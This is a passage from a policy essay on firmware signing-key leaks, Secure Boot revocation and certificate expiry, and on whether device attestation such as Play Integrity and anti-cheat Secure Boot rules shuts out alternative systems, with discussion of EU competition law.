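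| MSI, April 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys | 116 MSI devices |
| MSI, April 2023 | 27 firmware-signing keys | 57 MSI products |
| MSI, April 2023 | One Intel key for PC makers | 14 devices from several manufacturers |
| Clevo, early 2025 | Two Boot Guard keys | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

A ransomware gang stole MSI's keys and published them. Clevo's keys were in a firmware update package that anyone could download, some of them in unencrypted files. AMD's processors checked the signatures on updates to their internal code with an example key from a US government publication, so Google's researchers could forge valid updates.

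These counts measure exposure, not how often anyone used the keys in an attack. But they weaken the argument that vendors should hold the keys because they protect them better. Vendors can afford secure key storage, yet several left private keys in source code, in an update package or on a network that criminals could reach.

A leaked Boot Guard key is also much harder to replace than a leaked platform key. The platform key is in rewritable storage, so the owner or a firmware update can replace it, and Microsoft and its partners have published a tool that does this. Boot Guard relies on fuses that are very hard to change after manufacture. The maker can issue clean firmware, but the machine will still accept an attacker's firmware signed with the leaked key. Matrosov and Pagani still found firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys among images released in 2025.

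Makers can limit the damage from a leak by using more keys. Lenovo had 154 different platform keys in the firmware that Matrosov and Pagani examined, while Acer had six. A single leaked key would affect a larger share of Acer's machines, but Lenovo has far more keys to protect.

### Why vulnerable bootloaders stay trusted

When Microsoft adds a bootloader to the forbidden list, it also blocks legitimate copies, which may be on recovery disks, installation media and backups. A company that revokes too early may be unable to start the disk it needs for a repair. Microsoft warns that even reformatting the disk doesn't undo a revocation, and tells customers to test thoroughly before revoking.

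Microsoft has therefore moved slowly. BlackLotus, a bootkit that researchers discovered in 2023, got past Secure Boot with an old Windows bootloader that PCs still trusted. According to *Additional guidance for devices using Secure Boot to address CVE-2023-24932*, a copy of Microsoft's advice on a Windows forum, Microsoft released the protection in May 2023 but left it off by default and planned to apply it in phases. Three years later, an administrator commented on a Microsoft event page that the certificate behind the old Windows bootloaders was still due to be added to the forbidden list sometime in 2026.

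Bootloaders from other companies are harder to track. ESET (2026), a security company, found 11 old copies of shim with Microsoft's signature that let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. The attacker can bring a copy along, so a PC may be at risk even if its owner has never used Linux. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*, ESET reported them in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June.

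Four months is reasonable for a coordinated fix, but shim's developers had repaired one of the flaws almost a decade earlier, and nobody had revoked the old copies. Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026) explains that a public record of shims sent for signing began only in 2017, so nobody knows how many earlier ones PCs still trust.

Newer copies of shim support a faster method, in which one rule blocks every version of a program below a certain number. Older copies predate these rules and ignore them, so Microsoft has to block each of those copies separately. Matrosov and Pagani also found that the forbidden list on the website of the UEFI Forum, the standards body, lacked some of Microsoft's entries for more than six months. Any PC maker that used the Forum's list left its customers open to a publicly known attack.

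### What happened when the 2011 certificates expired

The expiry of Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates was a large test of whether vendors could replace keys on machines they had already sold. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), the certificate for the key-exchange key expired on 24 June, the one for third-party boot software on 27 June and the one for Windows itself on 19 October.

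*Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported Microsoft's warning that PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates would enter a "degraded security state". On 24 October, after the last expiry date, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that such PCs still started but no longer received security fixes for the boot process.

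Secure Boot ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. This kept the PCs running, but they also go on trusting old, vulnerable bootloaders until someone adds those to the forbidden list. A PC that has only the 2011 key-exchange key can't accept additions to the list signed with the new key, so it may miss the next revocation.

Microsoft says the "vast majority" of PCs received the new certificates automatically, but gives no figure. Some PCs needed new firmware from their maker first, and some makers no longer supply it for older models. The maker's platform key controls changes to the key-exchange keys, so Microsoft could not complete the change without the makers' cooperation. Dividing the keys between companies stops Microsoft from acting alone, but it can leave owners without the new certificates if one of the companies stops supporting their PCs.

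The update also caused trouble. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) describes HP computers that got stuck at a BitLocker screen after a firmware update and failed to install the certificates. Microsoft paused the rollout for groups of PCs with known faults. At a question session in July, administrators complained of repeated requests for BitLocker recovery keys, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026). Microsoft's engineers answered that these requests were not an expected part of the update and usually indicated a problem with the device's firmware or its TPM registers.

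Overall, the change went better than one would expect from the key leaks. Most of the damage was gradual, because an expired certificate, unlike an expired licence, doesn't stop a PC from running.

### Schoen's predictions on the web and on phones

Schoen predicted that websites would use attestation to insist on particular browsers, and that software companies would use it to shut out compatible programs. Three later developments come close to what he described:

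| | Web Environment Integrity | Play Integrity | Secure Boot and TPM rules in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service learns | Whether the visitor's device and software satisfy an approved checker | Whether the app is unaltered and the phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified | Whether Secure Boot is on and, for some games, whether there is a TPM |
| Who it can turn away | People with unapproved browsers or operating systems | Users of GrapheneOS and other alternative systems | Linux players and owners of some older PCs |
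| Reason given | Bots, advertising fraud and cheating | Fraud and altered apps | Cheats that load before the game's protection |
| Official action by late 2026 | None; Google withdrew the proposal in 2023 | Complaints to the European Commission, but no known ruling | None known |

Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity in 2023. A website would request a token from the browser, and a checker, such as the maker of the phone's operating system, would sign a statement about the device. Critics, including Firefox's maker, Mozilla, objected that websites could use the system to exclude new browsers and operating systems.

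The engineers had considered a partial defence called a holdback. The browser would supply no token for a small share of visitors, perhaps 5% or 10%, even if their devices were in order. A website that refused everyone without a token would then lose real customers. Like Owner Override, the holdback would protect choice by making reports less useful, since fraudsters could hide among the visitors without tokens. Public criticism led Google to abandon the whole proposal in November 2023, without a ruling from any regulator, and Google turned to a narrower tool for media inside Android apps.

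On phones, Schoen's bank example has come true. An app can ask Google's Play Integrity service for a verdict on the phone, and many banking apps do. GrapheneOS can't get the stronger verdicts, even on a phone with a locked bootloader and current security updates, because Google has not certified it. In a complaint to the European Commission, posted on the GrapheneOS forum as *I sent this email to ec-dma@ec.europea.eu*, a user objected that versions as old as Android 5 passed even though they had received no security updates for eight years.

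If that is right, security alone can't explain the rule. Google has since started requiring recent updates for its strongest verdict on newer Android versions, which answers part of the complaint but doesn't help GrapheneOS. A bank could check GrapheneOS without Google's verdict. Android's hardware attestation reports which key the phone used to verify its system, so the bank could add the GrapheneOS key to its list of accepted keys. But each bank would have to do this work for a small number of customers, which is the obstacle Schoen described in 2004.

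Google's main figure in defence of the service is that apps with Play Integrity features see about 80% less unauthorised use, on average, than other apps. This is weak evidence about fraud, because unauthorised use includes altered copies and installations from outside Google's store. Blocking these reduces unauthorised use even if none of those users would have stolen anything. Companies that adopt the service may also differ from those that don't. A bank could show whether the check works by publishing its fraud losses per customer before and after introducing it, along with the number of honest customers it refused, but no bank appears to have done so.

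### Attestation in online games

Companies have a better case in games, because a player who cheats harms other players. Riot Games has required a TPM and Secure Boot for *Valorant* on Windows 11 since 2021. In 2025, Electronic Arts required Secure Boot for *Battlefield 6*, and Activision required both a TPM and Secure Boot for that year's *Call of Duty*. The companies want to stop cheating software that starts before the game's protection and then hides from it.

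Maruccia, in *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*, notes that such rules put people with Linux or older gaming PCs at a disadvantage. The Secure Boot requirement only partly explains the disadvantage for Linux users, since Linux can start under Secure Boot. The games' protection programs also generally work only on Windows, and the publishers would have to write and maintain a Linux version.

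Electronic Arts said its protection system had blocked 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper in the first two days of the *Battlefield 6* public test. Some cheaters still got through, and the company said Secure Boot was never meant to be a complete solution. The figure covers the whole system, so to measure what Secure Boot adds, a publisher would have to compare cheating in similar matches with and without the requirement.

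The Secure Boot check can also miss cheaters, because a player who controls the platform key can turn Secure Boot on and approve their own cheating software. To catch this, the publisher has to examine a signed report of register 7 and reject keys it doesn't know, which would also shut out honest players who use their own keys. Games still offer no way to satisfy both publishers and these honest players.

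### Whether owners look after keys better

Little direct evidence exists about owner-held keys, partly because few people use them. Phones locked with an owner-chosen key are probably even rarer than rooted ones. No known leak of owner-held keys matches the scale of PKfail, but nobody has searched for one the way Binarly searched vendors' firmware.

People do lose private keys that nobody else has a copy of. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated in 2017 that roughly a fifth of all bitcoins then existing were out of reach, largely because of lost keys. Losing a platform key is much less serious, since the owner can usually replace it.

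Missed updates are the greater danger. The administrator who commented on Microsoft's event page did not know the revocation was coming and thought any action could wait, particularly on virtual machines whose missing platform keys complicated the update. A professional missed the notice for three years, so a home user who manages a forbidden list alone will probably do worse.

An owner's mistake affects fewer people than a maker's. Suppose a million owners each have their own key and 1% of the keys leak in a year. Attackers could tamper with 10,000 machines, but would need a different key for each. If a maker uses one key for a million machines and has the same 1% chance of losing it, an average of 10,000 machines a year still become vulnerable, but a single leak exposes all million at once. Thieves also have much more reason to steal the maker's key. So owners can be somewhat more careless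 than makers without causing more harm overall, though no one has measured how careless they are.

### Which safeguards the record supports

The record best supports replaceable keys. An owner with one of the unsupported Intel products can remove the test platform key without waiting for Intel, but no one can easily remove a leaked key from a PC's fuses, or from any other chip with a permanent key. That includes an AI chip whose maker might one day leak its key. Replacing a key has to require someone with authority over the machine, or malware could replace it too.

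A service can still refuse a machine whose owner can replace its keys. Banks turn away GrapheneOS users because they have replaced their phone's boot key. Independent certification would help more than replaceable keys. A body that doesn't sell an operating system could test GrapheneOS and Google's Android against the same published standard, and banks could accept any system that passed. The public shim reviews show that outside scrutiny of boot software is practical. Without a record, the number of shims from before 2017 is unknown. Certification costs money, so small projects would need a low fee or a subsidy.

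Governments can also write the problem into their rules. According to a post apparently from the GrapheneOS developers in the thread *it might actually be over*, the EU's standards for digital wallets and age checks at first required Google's Play Integrity service by name. The EU then removed the name, but the post predicts that most apps will use the service anyway. Requiring apps to accept any independently certified system would do more to prevent this than leaving the choice open.

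Competition law has done little about attestation so far. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts what the largest technology companies may do with their platforms. The GrapheneOS developers say in *GrapheneOS is taking action against anti-competitive Play Integrity API* that they are in contact with the European Commission. *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team* quotes a reply to a forum user's complaint, in which officials promised to take the information into account but announced no action.

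The European Commission can move quickly once it opens a case. It took less than six months, from January to July 2026, to decide how Google must open 11 Android features to other companies' AI services, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. Kleidermacher and Liderman, both Google security executives, objected in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026) that the measures undermine Android's security. The decision doesn't settle whether a bank may refuse GrapheneOS, but Google is likely to make the same argument if the Commission takes up that question.

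The Act allows a company to take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system. A company could use this exception to pass off a commercial motive as a security concern, the risk Bechtold described. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, a legal analysis of the July decision, argues that the decision gives Google back some discretion that the Commission had denied Apple, and that checking compliance will take more of the regulator's staff and judgement. An independent security standard would make compliance easier to check, because Google would have to explain why a system that met the standard was still unsafe.
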